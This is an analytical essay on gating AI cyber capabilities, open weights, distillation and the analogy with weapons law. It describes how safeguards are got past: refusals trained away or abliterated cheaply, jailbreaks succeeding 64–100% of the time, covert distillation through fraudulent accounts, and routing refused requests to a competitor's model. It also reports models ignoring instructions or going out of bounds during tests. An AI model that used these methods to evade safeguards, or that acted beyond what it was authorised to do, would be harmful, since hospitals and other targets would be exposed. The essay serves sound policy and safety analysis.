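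Checking users of public models would be much harder. Anthropic has said that Fable is deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even at a million checks a day, verifying 200 million users would take more than six months. A driving licence often wouldn't be enough. A foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card, so Anthropic would wrongly bar some permanent residents unless it asked for a second document.

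Many users never log in to Anthropic's service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may have to control access through internal tools, automated agents and other systems that pass requests to a restricted model. If a bank in New York has built Fable into its customer service software, Anthropic sees the bank's API key, and only the bank might know that the person typing is a Brazilian tourist.

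The public would therefore probably lose access again, except perhaps for users Anthropic had already verified. When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it promised the government earlier access to new models and faster reports of jailbreaks, but did not announce a nationality check. That seems reasonable, because checking everyone would take up honest users' time and reduce their privacy, and would mainly prepare the company for an order that did little to separate attackers from defenders.

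### Duties to screen users since June

American law already requires some screening. Harvard Law Review's essay notes that sanctions on Russia extend to certain cloud-based services, so a provider covered by them must know something about where its customers are. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of export-controlled items. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips through the cloud. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly to address even that concern. The bill was still pending when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, and several lawyers took its existence as a sign that BIS lacked the power it was using.

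For the most capable models, the government has relied more on informal pressure. Under the June executive order, developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Taking part is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. On the day some organisations regained Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that it had shared with the government, at the government's request. So officials can influence which organisations get a new model first, but they do not decide which of their employees should get an exploit.

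State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer could explain its identity checks in such a framework, but publishing a framework is a different duty from checking customers. A House bill introduced in June would similarly require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

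A draft that senators were negotiating in September could matter more for user screening. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither the draft nor the House bill had become law by early December 2026. Depending on its final wording, a duty of care could lead developers to screen users without explicitly requiring it. If a thief used a model to attack the hospital, a court might ask whether a reasonable developer would have checked who was requesting a working exploit. Developers with good verification could show that they had checked. Others might decide it was safer to refuse both the thief and the engineer.

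## When copies leave the developer's control

Applied to a model, the effects limb of the weapons test concerns whether a capability stays with the people the developer chose to serve. The developer can influence this as long as every request passes through a service it controls, where it can apply classifiers, identity checks, access tiers and bans. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of these. Nobody can then treat the hospital's engineer and the thief differently, so the same prompt gets both of them the same exploit.

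In June, Anthropic could shut off Fable for every customer within hours. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can never withdraw the model, control who uses it or improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded.

### Publishing the weights

Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu, briefly limited who could use its new model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. During that time it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the 320-billion-parameter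 model under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added protections including systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy of the model. Screening and monitoring protect only a service that runs them, and a thief with a private copy has no reason to run them.

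Those refusals are weak even if nobody alters the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, a US government body, found a similar weakness in the previous version. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused on ten exploit-development tasks that did not state a malicious purpose.

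### Why refusals can be trained away

A model learns most of what it knows about software from huge amounts of text and code. Training it to refuse comes later, uses far less data, and mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge rather than removing it. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples that reward compliance, which weakens the refusals but leaves the knowledge intact. Another method, abliteration, suppresses the internal signals that lead to a refusal.

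Removing an open model's safeguards costs very little compared with building a model. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis, which put the price for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. A gang that extorts hospitals can easily afford that. CAISI tested refusals using only prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open model.

### Stolen weights

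A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without the classifiers on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot cut off access. The forum members who used Mythos Preview in April had access only to a running model, which a developer can revoke.

Weights can also leak from people who were allowed to have them. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had checked the recipients, but that did little to limit who could use the model once a copy was public.

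A spy agency that stole the weights of a model like Mythos would probably keep them secret, since publishing them would alert the developer and help rival states. A few of the people the developer most wanted to exclude would then have the capability, but hospital engineers would not. In that respect a secret theft is worse than an open release, though it would help far fewer attackers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, catalogues about 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. Large weight files are harder to steal over a network because they take longer to copy. Moonshot, another Chinese company, has published a model called Kimi K3 with 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 2.8 terabytes. If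 a closed model were as large and its developer limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 32 days to copy it, which would give security staff a good chance of noticing. The limit doesn't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, doesn't require the original model's weights. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that seven Chinese companies had been covertly distilling Claude.

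| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

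A classifier that detects dangerous requests would miss most of this, because an ordinary programming question is harmless by itself. Identity checks can also miss the real user. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. That customer did not know Claude was doing the work, and Anthropic saw the customer only as one of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

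A distilled model, which is trained on exchanges copied from another model, does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Fable therefore has a separate classifier for distillation. Anthropic feared that somebody would release the copied abilities without safeguards.

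Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that attacks like this made debates about publishing weights futile. The 2026 evidence only partly supports them. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Fable's restrictions protected Fable, but Zhipu still benefited from the abilities of a less protected competitor.

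These counts and attributions come from Anthropic, and the counts measure traffic, not how much the copying helped. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, so copying explains only some unknown part of its skill.

### Leaving the dangerous ability out

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to train the model so that it never learns dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and then trying to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. Filtering worked over ten times better than earlier safeguards added after training, and the filtered models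 did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for example through a search tool. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and larger ones may infer more of what the filter removed. A developer has to filter the data before the main training begins, so the method can't repair an existing model.

Tamper-resistant training can start with a finished model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly simulated an attacker's training and adjusted the model so that the attack failed. Their safeguards withstood hundreds of training steps in real attacks. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to an attack could defeat such defences.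 An attacker with a private copy can keep trying new settings without being warned or banned.

In October 2026, Moonshot removed hacking data from the middle and later stages of a commercial model's training before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit benchmark fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. Most of the measured ability therefore remained. One likely reason is that Moonshot started from the same base model as Kimi K3 and did not repeat the first and largest stage of training. Another is that writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of code as debugging. Both can involve spotting memory errors, for example, and a developer cannot remove that skill nearly as cleanly as it can remove papers on enhancing viruses.

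Filtering does not discriminate between users, because it denies the ability to the engineer as well as the thief. A developer could publish a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one for vetted customers, but only the gating of the unfiltered model would discriminate between users.

### How far behind the open models are

Gating matters most for abilities that attackers can't get from an open-weight model. Several groups have measured the gap in cyber skills.

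| Tester | Open model | Work tested | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview (slightly better) | Under 5 months |

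Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months during most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed.

The gap seems smaller for individual exploits than for whole attacks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But in a test by the security lab Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a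 model that succeeds on them may still fail against a well-run bank.

GLM-5.3 came close to a model from April, but Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger cyber models since then. This evidence therefore doesn't show that open models match the best closed ones available in December.

For biology, the best available estimate is a lag of months, but it rests on far less testing than the figure for cyber. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, but CAISI scored the answers on willingness and detail, not on whether they were correct.

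### What a few months are worth

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which gave defenders roughly that long a head start. They found many flaws in that time but repaired far fewer.

Repairs that defenders make during a delay can eventually prevent more harm than the delay itself. Suppose an open model would let attackers do 100 units of extra harm a month. Delaying its release by five months prevents 500 units. If defenders use those months to make repairs that reduce the later harm by a fifth, the repairs prevent 20 units a month after release and reach 500 units after 25 months.

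Repairs can also help attackers for a while, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model produced web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the team had spent over $100,000 on setup and testing. The fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster.

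Gating offers little protection once an open model can do the same task, as Rescorla argued, and users can automate the switch between models. In May, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer service. The platform's developer built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, and later added a test that failed if any such request reached Claude. Gating still withholds the capabilities that the best closed models have and open models lack. That margin may matter for longer in biology, because a virus can't be countered with a patch as a software flaw can.

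### The case for open weights

A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records or details of its security flaws to an AI company. Its engineer can adapt the model to the hospital's systems and keep using the same version for years. No developer can reject the engineer for lacking a certificate, and no government can switch the model off, as happened to Fable's customers for 18 days in June. An open model can also be far cheaper. On cyber tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI estimated a cost of $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5.

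Researchers also need model weights for some safety work, including part of AISI's own. Z.ai wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies. Such tools can help. In the Firefox experiment, Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unpublished flaw, which they reported and Mozilla fixed.

The disagreement is mostly about how much harm comes with these benefits. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, there was little public evidence of disaster. An exploit is also only one step in a crime. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if the victim visits the attacker's page. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures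 in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about criminals who use privately run teams of hacking agents at every stage of a break-in. A quiet month or two is good evidence against immediate collapse but weaker evidence against this slower change, because criminals need time to reorganise and private copies leave no records for a developer to investigate.

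The benefits seem to justify releasing a model whose dangerous skills other open models already have. They are a weaker argument for being the first to release a model with a new dangerous skill, because a developer can still release the model after waiting but can't take it back after releasing it too early.

### Copies, mines and microbes

Publishing a model's weights is not indiscriminate in the way that releasing smallpox would be, even though whoever releases them loses control in both cases. Open weights outlast the reason for their release, as landmines do, and can spread far beyond the first recipient, as pathogens can. But a mine explodes when a child steps on it, and a pathogen multiplies inside people who never chose to carry it. Weights do nothing until someone runs them, and they spread only when someone, or software that someone has set running, copies them. After the release,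 a thief still has to decide to steal the hospital's records.

That difference is smaller when a model works as an agent, because it may do things its user never asked for. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Someone still has to start the agent and give it network access.

Deleting one copy of a model achieves almost nothing while others remain online, whereas each mine that a clearance team removes makes a field safer. However, a model's old exploits become less useful as people update their software, but it may find new ones, and some hospital equipment never gets updates.

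An AI developer has no reliable equivalent of a mine's self-destruct mechanism, because whoever holds the weights can ignore an expiry date in the licence or remove a timer from the software. The developer can control the timing only before release, by withholding the weights until people have had a reasonable chance to repair what the model can break.

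## Where the comparison with weapons fails and where it holds

Writers disagree about whether to compare AI with weapons at all. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary, calls AI a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, take nearly the opposite view, partly because the systems that translate text can also identify targets. Neither position helps a developer decide whether the hospital's engineer should get a working exploit. Examining the differences between AI and weapons one at a time is more useful, because some matter much more than others.

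### Whom weapons law protects

Under weapons law, the user's character is irrelevant. The principle of distinction protects civilians regardless of who is firing, so an invading army that shells only enemy tanks complies with it, and a defending army that shells a village violates it. A developer, by contrast, first considers who is asking, and would refuse to help a thief even if the theft would harm only its intended victim.

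This is probably the most serious objection, because it means that discriminating between users is not a version of the weapons test. The best reply is that developers screen users mainly because they can't see who will get hurt. The hospital's patients need protection from a break-in, whatever the intruder's character, and checking the user protects them indirectly. But if that is why developers check users, they should also use any evidence they can get about the target itself.

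### Tools that nobody built as weapons

A rifle is made to injure, while most of what a model produces is harmless. AI Frontiers adds that AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium for governments to control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) disagrees, because few organisations have the computing power to build leading models. It instead points out that inspectors can draw a fairly sharp line between peaceful and military nuclear work, since a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. Exploits have no such line, because the code used to prove that a server is vulnerable can often be used to break into it.

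*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested cryptography as a closer comparison. Like AI, it consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, has many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. The United States relaxed its export controls on strong encryption after a long dispute, as Khlaaf and colleagues recount. That precedent fits open-weight models quite well but fits hosted models badly, because someone who publishes an encryption algorithm doesn't handle the messages people encrypt with it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic process every request to their own services.

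Weapons lawyers can reply that their field already deals with things nobody built as weapons. The ICRC (2022) observes that new means of warfare can be computer code, and that dual use makes them harder to define. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition of AI weaponization that draws on humanitarian law. It covers deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, or a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm or materially help someone do so. The capability must be available at once or after "trivial modification", so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets doesn't qualify.

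Many general-purpose models might meet this definition, though. Gupta and Reddie count the ability to generate exploits for unknown flaws as a weaponized capability whatever the developer intended, and removing GLM-5.3's refusals for about $1,200 looks like a fairly trivial modification. A definition this broad seems better suited to single capabilities than to whole models. Calling GLM-5.3's exploit-writing a weapons capability at least identifies what might need restricting, whereas calling the whole model a weapon gives no guidance on how to treat its translations.

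### The choice between the model and the harm

After a model writes an exploit, somebody still has to decide to run it. This is a good objection to comparing the model with a weapon when the model has only explained a flaw, but it gets weaker as less remains for the user to do.

In chemistry, for example, cloud laboratories accept instructions over the internet and use robots to carry out experiments. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), warns about combining these laboratories with AI design tools. In principle, a user could then design and make a complex molecule without touching the ingredients. The only human choice left might be whether to submit an order, although the laboratory could still refuse it.

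A user's later choice also does not always excuse whoever supplied the means. Arms transfer rules require an exporting state to consider what the buyer will do with the weapons. An AI developer at least knows when it is supplying a finished attack rather than an explanation.

### Wartime rules and peacetime companies

The ban on indiscriminate weapons binds parties to armed conflicts, so a company doesn't break it by serving a thief in peacetime. But humanitarian law may affect private companies indirectly. States must ensure respect for it, which in Buchan's view requires them to stop private actors from developing or supplying means of warfare that break it, such as indiscriminate software. That duty could cover a firm that sells self-spreading malware to armies, though it is hard to see how it would cover a public chatbot.

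Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting viral spread*, borrow the principle without claiming that the law applies. They propose a non-binding norm for cyber operations that are too limited to count as a use of force. Under it, states would have to design these operations to avoid indiscriminate damage. Developers could likewise borrow from weapons law, provided nobody mistakes the result for a legal duty.

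### Systems that change and can refuse

A rocket's design may stay the same for years, while a developer may retrain a classifier every few weeks. Kaminska and colleagues consider it impractical to repeat a full legal review after every software edit. Weapons reviewers partly address this problem by repeating the review only after a material change.

But small changes can add up. If each weekly update raises the share of harmful requests let through by 0.2 percentage points, no single update looks significant, but after 50 weeks the share has risen by ten points. A developer should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully reviewed, as well as with the previous week's.

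The other difference favours AI. An artillery shell cannot detect that its coordinates are those of a school, but a model may recognise that a supposed test server belongs to a power company and refuse to continue. Developers therefore have a safeguard that gunmakers lack, and it is harder to excuse a developer that doesn't use it.

The ICRC insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, even if machines perform some technical tasks. This requirement concerns commanders, but a similar point applies to software companies. Nobody can hold a model accountable for a wrong answer, so the company that trained it must take responsibility for what the model allows and refuses. The model's judgment is also limited by its evidence, and the GTG-1002 operators supplied false evidence when they posed as a security firm.

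### The general purpose criterion

Chemical weapons law is a closer match for AI than the ban on indiscriminate weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model because the treaty governs ingredients, equipment and factories that also have civilian uses. The Convention's definition, as reproduced by ASSET, a European project on science in society, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

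Chlorine shows how the criterion works. Water companies use chlorine as a disinfectant, but armies have also used it to kill people. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* points out that the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals don't include it. A shell full of chlorine is still a chemical weapon, because the OPCW applies the criterion to any chemical intended for weapons purposes, listed or not. The criterion therefore also covers new poisons as soon as they are invented.

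The Biological Weapons Convention uses similar language, banning biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A clinic can justify a few vials of botulinum toxin for treating muscle spasms, but not a barrel.

These treaties avoid two problems with the weapons comparison because they apply in peacetime and reach private people through national legislation. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2018), for example, excludes from its definition of chemical weapons any chemicals intended for peaceful purposes, protection against toxic chemicals, or law enforcement. The definition therefore depends on the purpose of possession, which weapons law mostly ignores.

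The criterion also sets an unusual default, since a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. A developer that applied this default to every request would have to ask users why they wanted a letter translated. The default makes sense only for a short list of dangerous capabilities.

Purpose is as hard to determine in a laboratory as in a chat. Types and quantities matter so much because an inspector who cannot observe intentions can still identify a substance and weigh it. These checks require a body to carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the OPCW, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal way to verify compliance, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes.

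### "Types and quantities" of capability

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, contained an early attempt to list the dangerous types of capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adopted its list, which included making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, and enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws.

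These categories are too broad for the hospital engineer's request. Gupta and Reddie suggest a finer distinction for chemistry, between describing a nerve agent and proposing a workable way to make one. A similar scale for the flaw in the hospital's remote-access system might run from explaining the flaw, to code that detects it, to an exploit that proves entry is possible but changes nothing, to one that copies records or spreads by itself. The engineer's purpose justifies the harmless exploit but not the one that spreads.

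Quantity is harder to define for software because copying it costs almost nothing. A kilogram of nerve agent can poison a limited number of people, while a single exploit may work on every machine that lacks the fix. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each state to a total of one tonne of the chemicals it restricts most tightly, but a limit on lines of code would be pointless.

The computing power used to train a model, which US policy has often relied on, isn't a good measure either. Gupta and Reddie give the example of Ukraine's armed forces, which deploy small, specialised models on chips about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A better measure would be what a customer can do with a capability, such as how many machines the customer may attack or how many molecules it may rank. The OPCW report describes researchers who adapted a commercial drug-discovery model to generate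 tens of thousands of molecules, all predicted to be highly toxic. A chemist checking one drug for side effects doesn't need to generate large sets of toxic molecules.

The table shows how a developer might compare requests with their stated purposes. The examples are hypothetical.

| Stated purpose | Type that fits | Quantity that fits | Request that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a hospital's servers for one flaw | Exploit that proves entry and changes nothing | The hospital's 30 servers, for one week | Code that copies records or spreads |
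| Teach a security class | Exploit for an old, public flaw | One practice machine | Exploits for unannounced flaws |
| Check a new drug for side effects | Toxicity predictions | The drug and its close relatives | Thousands of molecules ranked by lethality |

This approach is attractive because liars get only what their claimed purpose would justify, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether users are honest. A thief who claims to be teaching a class gets an exploit for an old flaw, which is of little use against a hospital that has installed the fix.

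But attackers can divide a large number of requests among many accounts, as Alibaba did when it copied Claude's answers. Chemical inspectors face a related difficulty. The OPCW report warns that if people combine AI design tools with remote laboratories, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may reveal only part of their activity. It suggests that companies selling AI chemistry tools could verify users' identity and, where appropriate, their affiliation and purpose before unlocking advanced capabilities. They could also screen requests and test for dangerous abilities before release. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can only encourage companies to take these steps.

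The criterion also fails in the case that matters most here, where a thief posing as the hospital's engineer asks for one harmless-looking exploit to use on the hospital's 30 servers. The type and quantity requested fit the stated purpose, and the thief lacks only the hospital's permission.

### Permission to attack a machine

Target discrimination therefore matters again, especially when a model works as an agent that can attack computers itself. Such an agent needs to distinguish the machines it may access from those it may not.

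OpenAI had shown its service writing a React exploit for a vetted user. In a follow-up example published in May 2026, the user asked it to run the exploit against a live web address and execute `uname`, a command that reports a computer's operating system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber refused. It offered instead to identify affected software and to plan a check of systems the user's organisation owned, without using an exploit.

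At the next access level, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack program. The program would list targets from the web address in the request, look for machines likely to have the flaw, try the exploit on them, and save what the compromised machines returned. The model tested it only on a deliberately vulnerable practice service, where it worked. The web address was a placeholder, so the example doesn't show an attack on a real system.

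The two answers differed because the users had different access. Neither user had shown any right to attack the address, and the request contained no evidence of who owned it. OpenAI says it pairs the more permissive model with "approved-use scoping", but its post doesn't explain how that works. The example also shows how an agent can widen a job, because the user named one address and the program would make a list from it. A hospital's web domain may include a booking page or payroll system that another company runs, and the hospital's permission might not cover those machines.

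A developer could ask for proof that the customer controls each target. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already do this automatically by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site or add a record to the domain's settings. The hospital's engineer could do either within minutes, but most outsiders could not. However, someone can control a site without having permission to test it. An intruder who has taken over the website can add the file, and an employee with the right password may have no authority to order a test.

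Professional testers also work from a written scope, which usually lists the systems, dates and techniques that the owner has approved. A thief can forge this document, so the developer should confirm it with the hospital, using contact details the developer finds independently. The developer should also recheck the list when the test begins, because a web address on it may by then point to someone else's machine.

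Such checks catch errors that identity checks miss. If verified testers run 10,000 tests and enter the wrong address in one of every 500, they will aim 20 tests at strangers. Rechecking the testers' identities would prevent none of these mistakes, but comparing each address with a confirmed list would prevent nearly all of them. The comparison would also stop the engineer who plans to rob a former employer, because that employer would not confirm the test, though an engineer robbing a current employer might still pass.

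The developer should enforce the list outside the model, for instance with a network filter that blocks every other address, because even GPT-6 Cyber occasionally went out of bounds in OpenAI's tests. Buchan's battlefield example helps explain why the list must come first. A soldier who fires into a wood merely because the trees rustle is probably attacking indiscriminately, but probably not if he hears movement there after intelligence reports of an enemy attack from that wood. Likewise, an agent shouldn't treat a machine as a target just because it responds.

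All this works only if the attack runs through the developer's service. If the model outputs exploit code, the user can run it against any machine. A developer could have the model write code that runs only on the hospital's servers, but a skilled thief could remove the restriction.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Malware can nevertheless select its targets very precisely when its makers want it to. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant. As Kaminska and colleagues recount, a recruited insider carried the first version into the plant on a USB drive. The attackers later infected five of the plant's contractors with a modified version, which escaped and eventually reached more than 100,000 computers around the world.

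Stuxnet damaged almost none of the systems it infected. It checked for a particular type of industrial controller connected to a particular type of frequency converter running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, the range Natanz used. If it didn't find them, it did not run its payload, the part of the program that does the damage. The oil company Chevron was infected and reported no harm.

NotPetya, which several governments attributed to Russia, had no such check. In 2017 the attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that most companies doing business in Ukraine used. It then spread automatically, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and destroyed data wherever it could. The shipping company Maersk alone lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. The attackers had also collected the official registration numbers of organisations using M.E.Doc, so they could have known whose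 networks they had entered.

Rule 105 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies both parts of the weapons test, aim and effects, to cyber weapons. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, explains that the manual sets out a group of experts' views on how international law applies to cyber operations. It does not itself bind states. According to the Leiden Law Blog, a cyber weapon fails the effects part only if it spreads and has foreseeable effects that injure people or damage property.

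On that reading, Stuxnet's escape would probably not make it indiscriminate, since it did little outside Natanz. The law is unsettled even for NotPetya, which looks like an obvious failure to discriminate. The experts did not count the destruction of data as an attack unless it led to physical harm, though France and some other states take a broader view. Britain condemned NotPetya's "indiscriminate design", but by 2021 no state had formally said that NotPetya broke international law.

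Kaminska and colleagues argue that the usual distinction between a weapon's nature and its use makes little sense for automated malware, because its design determines what it will do after launch. This is mostly right, but Stuxnet's makers still chose how to release it, and releasing it through contractors let it escape. The check on its payload then limited the damage.

A check can also fail. CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, a hypothetical case from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, describes malware meant to activate only on an enemy's command system, but its makers see a moderate chance that it will spread and damage civilian computers with the same flaw. A developer has to measure how often the restriction works, as with the safety features of cluster munitions.

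Stuxnet withheld its payload unless it found the right equipment, and this is its most useful feature for AI agents to copy. An agent should likewise leave a machine alone if it cannot confirm that the machine is on the approved list. But investigators could work out how Stuxnet and NotPetya chose their targets by taking the programs apart. An agent may choose its actions as it goes, so investigators may not be able to tell from its code why it attacked a machine, and would also need records of its instructions and actions.

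Stuxnet's precision does not settle whether anyone had the right to sabotage Natanz. A thief could use an equally precise exploit to copy one hospital's records without affecting anything else.

### What developers can borrow from weapons reviews

Developers can still borrow the practice of assessing a system before release. Kaminska and colleagues want states to review cyber operations before launch, since NotPetya's makers could not have recalled it once it had spread to Maersk. The same reasoning applies most strongly to open weights and finished exploits, and less strongly to a hosted model, which its developer can switch off, although that doesn't undo the harm the model has already helped cause.

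The effects limb is useful here because it concerns what happens after the model answers. For the hospital's test, reviewers might ask whether the exploit can spread, whether the agent leaves a way in for others, and who keeps the list of vulnerable servers.

Weapons reviewers also judge a system by how it performs in the conditions where people will use it. Gupta and Reddie want the same for AI, with tests that specify the data, measure of success, setting and hardware. They criticise benchmarks that measure what a model knows about dangerous subjects but not what it can do. They also want evaluators to be independent of the companies whose models they test.

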